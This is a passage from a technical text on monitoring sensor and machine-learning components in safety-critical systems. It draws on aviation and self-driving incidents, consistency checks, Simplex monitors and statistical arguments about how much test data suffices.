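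Both values were normal for cruising flight. They agreed with each other, and the monitoring system gave no warning that the vanes were stuck. Later the crew slowed the aircraft to check that its automatic protections would prevent a stall. The frozen vanes kept these protections from triggering. The speed fell to 99 knots before a stall warning sounded. That warning came from the third sensor, which was still working.

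The frozen sensors explain why the protections failed, but other factors also contributed to the crew's loss of control. The automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up and then disengaged, and nobody adjusted it by hand. The pilots also lacked training for check flights and attempted this check at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual required at least 10,000.

On 5 November 2014, two frozen angle-of-attack vanes triggered a stall protection that the aircraft did not need on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that had left Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to an interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), the aircraft took off in rain, and about eight minutes later vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5° in air at −35 °C. The angle at which the stall protection activates falls as the Mach number rises. When it had fallen to 4.2°, the frozen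 reading exceeded it.

The co-pilot noticed something unusual on the speed display and switched off the autopilot. The protection activated immediately and lowered the nose. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute and lost about 4,000 feet before the captain levelled off by pulling his sidestick fully back. He had to hold it more than halfway back to stay level.

About a minute after the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers rejected the third source, the only correct one. They compared each angle with the average of all three. Suppose the frozen sources read 4.5° and the correct one 1.5°. The average is 3.5°, so the frozen sources are 1° away from it and the correct source is 2° away. When two sources share the same wrong value, the correct one is always twice as far from the average, so it reaches the rejection limit first.

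The computers used only sources 1 and 2 as long as both were available, so the rejection did not cause the descent, but it did remove the only evidence that those two sources were wrong. Using the median would not have helped, because when two of three values are equal, the median is that value. The A330 of Qantas Flight 72 had the same weakness, because its computers compared each source with the median.

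Maintenance technicians on the ground suspected the frozen sensors after looking at the angles the aircraft had sent automatically. On their advice, the crew switched off the data unit for sensor 2 almost an hour after the descent. Only one source then remained in use, so the computers changed to a simpler mode without the stall protection, and the captain no longer had to pull back. The flight landed safely with no injuries. An examination of the three sensors found no damage or contamination that explained why they had stuck.

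Airbus warned crews that if two or three vanes stuck at the same angle, even pulling the sidestick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. Its emergency procedure was to switch off two of the three data units. European regulators made the procedure mandatory in December 2014.

### Faults with a shared cause

A vote among three sensors relies on the premise that two of them will not fail at the same time. Suppose each sensor is faulty on one journey in 10,000. If the faults are independent, at least two of the three are faulty on about

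3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 journeys in 100 million.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as water during cleaning, disables two sensors on one journey in a million. Double faults become more than 30 times as common, although each sensor is almost as reliable as before. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent sources fail together. Testing sensors individually cannot show how often it happens.

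Tests can also miss the cause of a sensor failure. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) write that installation conditions in the waterproofing tests for such sensors could differ from those on an aircraft. They do not consider this difference a cause of the Flight 888T accident, but they call it a safety loophole. Further tests showed that a high-pressure jet could force enough water into a sensor to block it once the water froze.

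The table lists shared causes that could affect both sensors on a bearing of the invented train.

| Shared cause | What the two sensors do | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One fitter leaves both sensors loose | Both measure the air beside the bearing | Different mountings, and a separate inspection of each |
| Their common power supply weakens | Both read too low | A separate supply for each sensor |
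| Water enters both connectors | Both give similar wrong values | Different seals and cable routes |
| Both come from a batch that ages badly | Both drift at the same rate | Different sensor types or replacement dates |
| The same code converts both readings | Both have the wrong unit | Separately written code |

Separating duplicate sensors protects only against the causes of failure that engineers have considered. The two frozen sensors on Flight 888T were on opposite sides of the fuselage, but workers had rinsed both sides with water. Separate heaters for the vanes would not have helped, because the water froze inside the unheated sensor bodies. A rule later published by the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 family, and to inspect others and test their heating.

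Two sensors of different types are less likely to share a fault than two identical ones, but they also disagree more often when both are healthy. For example, an infrared thermometer may respond to a change in a bearing's surface temperature before a sensor inside a metal sleeve does. The comparison must then allow a larger difference or more time for the readings to agree, which makes small faults harder to find. Very close agreement between two identical sensors may mean that the same disturbance affects both.

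A value computed from other physical quantities can provide a more independent check. On Flight 888T, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. The frozen vanes made these weights differ, and the aircraft displayed a message telling the crew to check the weight. Any response to the discrepancy depended entirely on someone reading that message, and according to BEA findings reproduced by the pilot James Albright, the crew did not notice it.

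A system can also check each sensor for stuck values before comparing it with the others. On Flight 1829, the recorded angles from both frozen vanes had been constant for more than six minutes when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. A stuck-value rule could have flagged them, although it would need careful limits, because a healthy vane may also move very little in smooth air. On the train, two working sensors with independent noise of 0.5 °C should produce slightly different readings from one second to the next, so a difference of exactly zero between them for a whole minute suggests that both are stuck.

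The invented train can now have a guarantee that its sensors agree, as well as one about their timing. The two ten-second averages for a bearing, corrected for the pair's usual difference, must be within 1.5 °C of each other. At most one ten-minute window in 1,000 may violate this condition. The monitor must flag a violation within 20 seconds, and the fallback is again the fixed 100 °C alarm, applied to the higher reading.

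This guarantee covers agreement between the two sensors. It supports a claim about their accuracy only on the assumption that they don't fail together. The operator can prevent some joint failures, for example by forbidding the same fitter to replace both sensors on a bearing during one workshop visit.

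## Consistency between different sensors and subsystems

If a fitter leaves both temperature sensors on a bearing loose, their readings agree but are both wrong. Sensors that measure other quantities, such as speed and load, can still expose the fault. A bearing that has carried a full coach at 140 km/h for half an hour must be warm, so two readings close to the outside temperature are wrong.

### Predicting one reading from the others

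To use such a relationship, engineers predict one reading from the other sources and subtract the prediction from the measured value. The difference is the residual. Suppose that measurements on healthy bearings of the invented train produced the formula

T̂ = T_out + 0.25v + L,

where T̂ is the predicted bearing temperature in °C, T_out the outside temperature, v the average speed over the last half hour in km/h, and L the load on the axle in tonnes. At 20 °C outside, 140 km/h and 15 tonnes, the prediction is 20 + 35 + 15 = 70 °C. If the sensor reads 82 °C, the residual is 12 °C.

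Whether 12 °C is a lot depends on how accurate the prediction usually is. Suppose the formula itself has a standard deviation of 3 °C and the bearing sensor one of 0.5 °C. Errors in outside temperature, speed and load each add another 1 °C. If these errors are independent, the residual has a standard deviation of

√(9 + 0.25 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3.5 °C.

The monitor divides the residual by this figure and squares the result, giving (12/3.5)² = 11.8. If the errors are normally distributed, this square follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 10.83 only once in 1,000 checks. The monitor flags the reading because 11.8 is above that limit, which corresponds to a residual of √10.83 × 3.5, or about 11.5 °C, in either direction. With one check per ten-minute window, the healthy bearings of the whole train would cause about seven false flags a day.

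For several residuals at once, the monitor computes

d² = rᵀS⁻¹r,

where r lists the residuals and S is their covariance matrix. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, applied to residuals instead of raw readings. For two residuals, the limit for one false flag in 1,000 checks is 13.82. Suppose both bearings on an axle are 11 °C above their predictions. Each scores 9.9 and passes on its own. Adding the two scores gives 19.8, but this overstates the evidence, because an error in speed, load or outside temperature affects both predictions equally. The covariance matrix allows for the shared errors and gives 15.9, which is still above the limit.

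The calculated false alarm rate is accurate only if the errors are estimated accurately. If the true standard deviation were 5 °C instead of 3.5 °C, about 2% of the checks on healthy bearings would exceed the limit, and the number of false flags would rise from seven a day to almost 150.

The direction of the residual also helps identify the cause. A reading far below the prediction suggests a loose sensor or a wrong unit. For example, the unit error that turns 120 °C into 49 °C puts the reading 21 °C below the prediction. A reading far above the prediction may come from a bearing that is about to fail, so the monitor should pass it on with a warning and switch to the fallback only for low readings.

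The pattern across many residuals can show which source is wrong, while a single residual does not. If the speed feed wrongly reported 60 km/h for half an hour, all 64 predictions would drop by 20 °C and all 64 residuals would rise together. If only one of the 64 residuals is large, the cause is probably that bearing or its sensors.

This check misses faults whose readings match the prediction. While the train stays at 140 km/h, two sensors stuck at 71 °C look healthy even if the bearing is overheating. The check also misses a time stamp that is wrong by two minutes, because the error hardly changes an average over half an hour.

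### Correct readings that disagree

A large residual can also appear when every sensor works if the software compares the readings incorrectly. The table shows four causes, using the example of a car 50 metres from a stationary object and approaching it at 30 m/s.

| Cause | Example | Apparent displacement | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | One program sends feet and another reads them as metres | 114 m | Grows with distance |
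| Reference frame | The lidar measures from the roof and the radar from a bumper 2 m further forward | 2 m | Constant |
| Calibration | The camera points 1° to one side | 0.9 m | Grows with distance |
| Clocks | One sensor's clock is 100 milliseconds behind | 3 m | Grows with speed |

The clock error is easy to overlook because it causes no disagreement between the sensors while the car is parked, so a technician who checks them in a garage won't notice it. Engineers can therefore find the cause of a disagreement by recording how it varies with speed and distance.

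Software can convert all positions to one reference frame and move each object by its speed multiplied by the time between the two measurements. Some uncertainty remains. For instance, if the clocks still differ by about 10 milliseconds, the position is uncertain by 0.3 metres at 30 m/s. Engineers should include this in the expected uncertainty of the residual, or the monitor will raise more false alarms the faster the car goes.

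### Cameras, lidar and radar

Self-driving cars often combine three types of sensor. A camera records colour and shape, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves. Learned components turn much of this data into lists of objects, each with a position and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". To compare two lists, the software first has to decide which entries describe the same object.

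Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built such comparisons for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and tested them in a simulator. They compared four lists of obstacles, one each from the camera, lidar and radar, and a fourth from the module that combines the other three. Four lists form six pairs, and each pair goes through three tests:

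- Detection: the two lists must contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both sensors cover.
- Position: matched obstacles must be less than 2.5 metres apart.
- Class: matched obstacles must have the same class.

At 30 m/s, a clock offset of 100 milliseconds would make the position test fail even if both detectors had located the obstacle correctly.

Comparisons over time use a single sensor. An obstacle should not vanish while it is within the sensor's range, and its position should change no faster than its speed allows. Engineers can also write model assertions, which Antonante and colleagues describe as logical constraints on a module's outputs. One such assertion might be that a pedestrian cannot move ten metres in a tenth of a second. On the invented train, an overheating probability that rises from 0.05 to 0.9 and returns to 0.05 within half a minute would break a similar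 rule, because steel does not heat and cool that fast.

These checks can be used during operation because they do not need correct answers to compare with. However, they do not catch consistent errors. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in every frame does not violate any rule against objects suddenly disappearing.

### Identifying the faulty module

A failed comparison shows that at least one of two modules is probably wrong. To find out which, Antonante and colleagues look for the combination of faults that best explains all the test results. Their probabilistic method gives each test a chance of detecting each fault and a chance of a false alarm. The probability that a test passes is the product

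∏ (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if module i is faulty and 0 if it is healthy, dᵢ is the chance of detecting its fault, and aᵢ the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the camera disagrees with the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other. Either the camera alone is faulty, or the other two both are. If we assume, for illustration, that each sensor has a 5% chance of being faulty, with probabilities of 0.9 for detection and 0.02 for false alarms, a fault in the camera alone is about 1,800 times as probable as faults in both the lidar and the radar. This calculation assumes that faults in the lidar and the radar would usually produce different errors. If the faulty lidar and radar always missed the same object, they would always agree, and the ratio would fall to about 18.

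The table gives the results of three methods on 165 test samples, each with 16 possible faults. The middle column shows how often a method was right about an individual fault, and the last column shows how often it was right about whether a sample had any fault.

| Method | Identifying the faults | Detecting that a fault exists |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both modules in a failed test as faulty | 84.9% | 89.1% |
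| Treat the less reliable module as faulty | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Find the most probable explanation | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The probabilistic method beat the fixed ranking of modules by only 24 judgements out of 2,640. It was clearly worse at detecting that a fault existed, because it sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A designer who only needs to know when to switch to a fallback would do better to react to any failed test. Knowing which module is faulty matters more to a designer who wants to continue with the remaining sensors, or to an investigator after an accident, but the probabilistic method found only 67% of the faults that occurred.

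Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults the 18 tests are guaranteed to identify. The number is five if every test fails whenever a fault is present, and three if a test may pass when everything it compares is faulty. If a test may pass in the presence of any fault, there is no guarantee. The number a developer can claim therefore depends on evidence about how the tests respond to faults.

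In one simulated scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera and lidar did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres the camera and the lidar both reported an empty road, so their lists matched and the alarm stopped. A system that had cancelled its braking as soon as the alarm stopped could still have hit the deer.

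### A verified monitor that uses learned outputs

Safety engineers often place a simple component beside a complex one and let it take over in an emergency. This arrangement, called Simplex, works only if someone has verified the simple component. Perception Simplex applies the idea to obstacles on the road. Its monitor groups lidar points by geometric rules, without machine learning. Analysis guarantees that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

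y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. With invented values of 0.01 and 0.2 metres, it would detect everything at least 0.7 metres high at a distance of 50 metres. From this distance, engineers can calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned detector misses a critical obstacle, the monitor brakes.

The monitor has no lane information, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path. Lane detection is usually a learned function, and safety standards normally keep unverified outputs out of a safety monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) sets out conditions under which the monitor may use them. Its monitor brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores those further away.

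Bansal and colleagues' central condition is that the monitor may use a learned function only if that function neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition in their design, but a preprocessing step that supplies the obstacle detector does not, because one fault in it could disable both the detector and the monitor. The condition also excludes functions that use the detector's output, since these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

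Suppose a lane-detection fault causes a dangerous failure with probability 0.3, an unmonitored obstacle-detection fault causes one with probability 0.8, and a lane-detection fault misleads the monitor with probability 0.5 (these values are invented). The formulas of Bansal and colleagues then give the following probabilities of failure.

| Faulty function | No monitor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
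|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The guarantee holds in the first row, where only obstacle detection is faulty. If both functions fail, the new design is riskier than the old one, because the monitor may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and ignore it. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal and point out that neither design provides a guarantee in this case, but in the example the probability of failure almost doubles.

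How often both functions fail together therefore matters. In the version that Bansal and colleagues tested, a single neural network detects lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output depends on the other, so the design meets their condition. The condition restricts how faults pass from one function to another but does not rule out a common cause, such as glare or fog, which could degrade both.

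The guarantee also assumes that all sensors deliver correct and timely data, that the car stays below the calculated speed, and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. The first assumption is an input-data condition that some other part of the system has to guarantee.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the learned system miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and in none with either Simplex design. When the obstacle was close by in the next lane, the car never crashed, but with Perception Simplex it completed only 10% of its runs because it braked to a stop. With Synergistic Simplex it completed 70%. Lane detection was correct throughout, so these tests do not measure the risk in the last row of the table.

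The design also sends information the other way. Before braking, the monitor can send the obstacle's location to the learned planner, which returns a new route for the monitor to check. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both directions together in one vehicle.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar and cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

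| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, by lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
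| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it treated an object that had been crossing the road for seconds as a new one with no known movement. The radar had estimated a speed at 5.6 seconds, but 0.4 seconds later the system treated the lidar detection as a new object and could not determine its velocity.

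The inconsistency arose in the processing of the sensor data; the sensors had not failed. Uber calibrated them about every six months and had last done so five days before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Two simple checks could have revealed the inconsistency. The first tracks the residual between an object's predicted and measured positions. The software predicted that the object was stationary, but each new position contradicted this, so the residual would have kept growing if the software had retained the track. The second is a model assertion, which could have flagged an object whose class changed several times in two seconds.

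There was enough time to act on such a warning. At 3.9 seconds before the collision, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at about 20 m/s. Within Uber's own limits on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. But the system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid needless emergency manoeuvres after false alarms. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

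Other safeguards failed too. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance was off, by design, during automated driving. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified.

In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, questioned why avoiding a collision should depend on classification at all. In his view, a car only needs to distinguish objects that it must not hit from light ones, such as plastic bags, that it may. The monitor in Perception Simplex similarly checks only whether an obstacle exists. But a car also has to predict whether an object beside its lane will enter it, and knowing the object's class can help. The woman was not in the car's path until the last seconds. Her crossing would also have put this case outside the guarantee of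 both Simplex designs, which assume that no obstacle crosses the road.

### Tesla's removal of radar

In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when poor visibility degrades the camera images. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise.

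NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for all materials related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for information on how its sensors perform in fog, smoke and glare. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports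 that the investigation was still under way in October 2026 and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

This evidence does not show that radar would have prevented the crashes. NHTSA is examining whether the software detects poor visibility and warns the driver, and a better camera-based method might do both. But software with only camera input must assess image quality from the images themselves. A radar that detects a vehicle where the camera shows an empty road provides evidence that does not depend on visible light.

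The argument against a second type of sensor is that it creates conflicts, and someone has to decide how the software resolves them. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and causes one false braking every 10,000 km. A radar misses one in 100 and causes ten false brakings over the same distance, perhaps because of reflections from bridges. If the errors are independent, these invented rates give the following results.

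| Rule | Missed obstacles | False brakings per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Use the camera alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Brake if either detects an obstacle | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Brake only if both detect it | 11 in 1,000 | Almost none |

Adding the radar makes the car either brake needlessly more often or miss more obstacles than with the camera alone. Needless braking is dangerous on a motorway, and Uber suppressed braking in Tempe because it feared needless manoeuvres. A developer could reasonably decide that the radar isn't worth adding for driving in good visibility.

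In glare, however, if the camera misses one obstacle in ten, a car without radar does too, while a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle misses one in 1,000. Software could also respond to a series of conflicts by slowing the car or alerting the driver instead of making an emergency stop. The radar would then help expose a degraded camera without every false reflection stopping the car. The stronger case is therefore for a second sensor with a tested rule for handling conflicts. Without such a rule, the three types of sensor on the car in the Tempe crash achieved little.

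### Deliberately falsified readings

Someone who falsifies live readings can keep them just inside the limits of a consistency check, as an attacker can with planted training data. The check therefore only restricts how far a false value can differ from the value it is compared with.

On the invented train, the two sensors on a bearing must agree within 1.5 °C. Someone who controls one sensor can therefore shift the average reading by at most about 0.75 °C without triggering the monitor. Someone who controls both can shift it much further, and only the residual check is left to detect the change.

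That check compares the reading with a prediction for a healthy bearing, not with the true temperature. If the prediction is 70 °C, any reading from 58.5 to 81.5 °C passes. When a healthy bearing is at 70 °C, a false reading that passes can therefore be off by at most 11.5 °C. But if the bearing is at 120 °C, a false reading of 70 °C would pass with a residual of zero despite being 50 °C too low.

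A stricter limit reduces how far a falsified reading can deviate undetected, but it also reduces availability. If the monitor flagged everything above the chi-square limit of 3.84, which healthy bearings exceed in 5% of checks, the permitted deviation would fall from 11.5 to 6.9 °C. The train would have about 350 false flags a day instead of seven. Comparing more independent sources is often a better defence, because the falsifier then has to control several feeds and keep them consistent.

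Even a deviation below the limit can change a learned component's output. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which changing a single pixel drastically altered a model's output. Engineers should therefore test the predictor with the largest deviations the monitors accept, including combinations across several feeds. If a permitted shift can move the overheating probability from above 0.3 to below it, the driver may receive no warning even though every check has passed.

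## How much data is enough

Engineers who test the predictor with falsified readings have to decide how many tests to run. They face a similar decision when they collect training data and when they choose how many readings a monitor examines before it raises an alarm. "Enough data" can refer to four different properties:

- Number is how many cases the data contain.
- Coverage is the share of relevant conditions, and combinations of conditions, that occur in the data at least once.
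- Representativeness means that conditions occur in the same proportions as in service.
- Independence means that the cases do not share circumstances that make them succeed or fail together.

A data set can have any one of these and lack another, as four examples from the invented train show.

| Data set | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A million readings from one bearing in one winter | Number | Independence, because neighbouring readings are nearly identical |
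| One journey for each combination of five load ranges and five ranges of outside temperature | Coverage | Representativeness, because a rare combination counts as much as a common one |
| A hundred ten-minute windows drawn at random from a year of service | Representativeness | Coverage, because it almost certainly contains no burning bearing |
| Recordings of four burning bearings on four different trains | Independence | Number |

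### Tests without a failure

Suppose the developer obtains recordings of 40 overheating bearings from 40 trains, and the predictor gives a timely warning for every one. This doesn't show that it never misses an overheating bearing. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

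The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n for large n. For 40 bearings, the limit is 7.2%, so the test does not rule out a predictor that misses one overheating bearing in 14.

To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 overheating bearings without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,700. An operator that records two overheating bearings a year would need 1,500 years to collect 3,000.

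A component that meets the claim can also fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass reliably therefore needs either a component much better than the claim requires or a larger test that tolerates some misses.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) expresses reliability as the probability that a component misclassifies an input drawn at random from the operational profile, a statistical description of how people will use the system. If all 40 overheating bearings came from freight trains, the 7.2% limit would be weak evidence about passenger trains.

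### Why video frames are not separate trials

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds. If a detector finds the runway in one frame, it will probably find it in the next, because the two frames show almost the same scene. The 3,000 frames therefore provide much less evidence about the detector than frames from 3,000 separate landings would.

Statisticians use a rough correction for cases that come in groups. If n cases form groups of m, they are worth about

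n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. The table applies this to 30 videos of 100 frames each, with no detection failure in any frame.

| Correlation within a video | Equivalent independent trials | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

When a test has no failures, all its outcomes are the same, so the correlation can't be estimated and there is no way to tell which row applies. The cautious choice is to count videos instead of frames.

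The freshness guarantee on the invented train has the same problem. A day without a violation gives 6,912 good windows, and if these were independent, the violation rate would be at most 0.04%. But one network fault could delay the readings of all 64 bearings at once. Then only the day's 108 time slots count as trials, and the upper limit on the violation rate is 2.7%, far above the permitted 0.1%.

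Training and test data also have to be independent of each other. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets, used to teach cars to draw road maps, in which the same places appear in both training and test data, so a model can score well by remembering a street. Scores dropped significantly when researchers separated the two sets geographically, and some earlier conclusions about which designs work best became doubtful. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem in the runway experiment by splitting their images by runway. But their 7,868 images show only 27 runways, so the amount of evidence they provide about unfamiliar runways is closer to 27 cases than to 7,868.

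### Road testing

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

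Claims about more common events require less driving to support. Injuries occurred at a rate of about 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the equivalent claim about injuries. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, because injuries and deaths may have different causes.

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and test miles that resemble the miles driven in service. A fleet that drives only on dry suburban roads can reach the required mileage without covering other conditions. A software update can also change the failure rate, and the earlier miles are then no longer direct evidence about the current version. Road testing alone was therefore an unpromising way to demonstrate safety before deployment, and Kalra and Paddock called for additional methods.

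### Coverage of conditions and their combinations

Engineers measure coverage by dividing the range of each condition into intervals and checking which intervals contain data. *LARD* (2023), which introduced the runway images that Dario and colleagues used, describes a landing by six parameters. Three give the aircraft's position (distance, vertical angle and lateral angle) and three its attitude (roll, pitch and yaw). Dividing each parameter into five intervals gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Even if each of the 7,868 images had a different combination, 7,757 combinations, about half, would have no image.

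A less demanding goal is to cover every combination of values for any two or three parameters. One image covers 15 pairs of values at once, so a carefully chosen set can be small.

| What the images must cover | Number of combinations | Fewest images that can cover them |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval of each parameter | 30 | 5 |
| Every combination of two parameters | 375 | 25 |
| Every combination of three parameters | 2,500 | 125 |
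| Every combination of all six parameters | 15,625 | 15,625 |

On the train, covering every pair of conditions would guarantee a test with a heavy load in a heatwave, but it could still miss a failure that also requires a new grease. Engineers therefore need some reason to believe that failures depend on only a few conditions at a time.

Coverage also depends on the limits of the ODD, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without them. *LARD 2.0* (2026) narrows the lateral angle from 4° to 3° on either side and widens the vertical angle from 2.2–3.8° to 1.8–5.2°. Apart from small differences in the reference points, an image taken 3.5° to one side is inside the old lateral limit but outside the new one.

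Engineers can also measure coverage in the opposite direction, by checking how much of the recorded driving fits their catalogue of scenarios. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes this measure alongside one of how much of the ODD the recorded driving covers. Recordings that fit no scenario show that the catalogue is incomplete, which a count of filled cells cannot show.

### A method for measuring ODD coverage

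The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so most of the work lies in deciding which cells matter. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose the following steps:

1. Combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Find out which parameters depend on one another, and whether a physical law or only a statistical pattern links them.
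3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical to safety.
4. Divide the remaining ranges into intervals, with finer ones where a parameter matters more for safety.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one data point, and turn the empty ones into new test scenarios.

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that issues instructions to climb or descend so that an aircraft avoids another. Its inputs are the altitude difference, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest and the previous instruction. These inputs gave 55,296,000 cells. They reduced the number to 192,000 by leaving out the previous instruction and assuming that the other aircraft flies level.

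Stefani and colleagues removed more cells because they could not physically lead to a near-collision. At its maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet a minute, an aircraft moves about 533 feet in ten seconds. A near-collision means an altitude difference of 100 feet or less, so with ten seconds left, only differences of up to 633 feet can lead to one. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

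The available data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). These low figures are unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage. The more useful result is a list of the 74,415 cells still empty in the smaller set, which can be tested next.

Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but this depends on their assumptions. Covering all 76,416 cells would still include no encounter with a climbing aircraft. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also risky, because a wrong instruction could send them back towards each other.

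As Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, a filled cell shows that the system has operated there but not whether it operated correctly. Even one correct result is weak evidence, because with n = 1 the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 29 independent successes in each cell, or about 2.2 million across all 76,416 cells. Lowering it to 0.1% in every cell requires about 229 million in total.

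### The right proportions

A test set that covers every condition can still give the wrong failure rate for service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be

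4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%.

Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results by the true proportions. For more complex surroundings, such as a railway line with its signals, crossings and weather, Wiesbrock assigns a probability to each class of situation and draws test cases in proportion. Each class should be narrow enough that the failure rate is roughly the same throughout. He admits that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically, but reports that even rough probabilities worked much better than choosing combinations without regard to how often they occur.

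But an average over representative data can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose 1% of windows in service combine a heavy load with a heatwave, and the bearing predictor is wrong in 10% of these and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 0.6%, and a representative test of 3,000 windows would contain only about 30 with both conditions. The developer should test more of these windows, report their error rate separately and weight them at 1% in the overall figure.

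To measure how far data depart from the intended proportions, engineers can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the intended share of condition x and Q(x) its share in the data. D is zero if all the shares match. With the German proportions as the target, the test set of mostly cats has a divergence of 0.36 and the set of mostly dogs one of 0.68.

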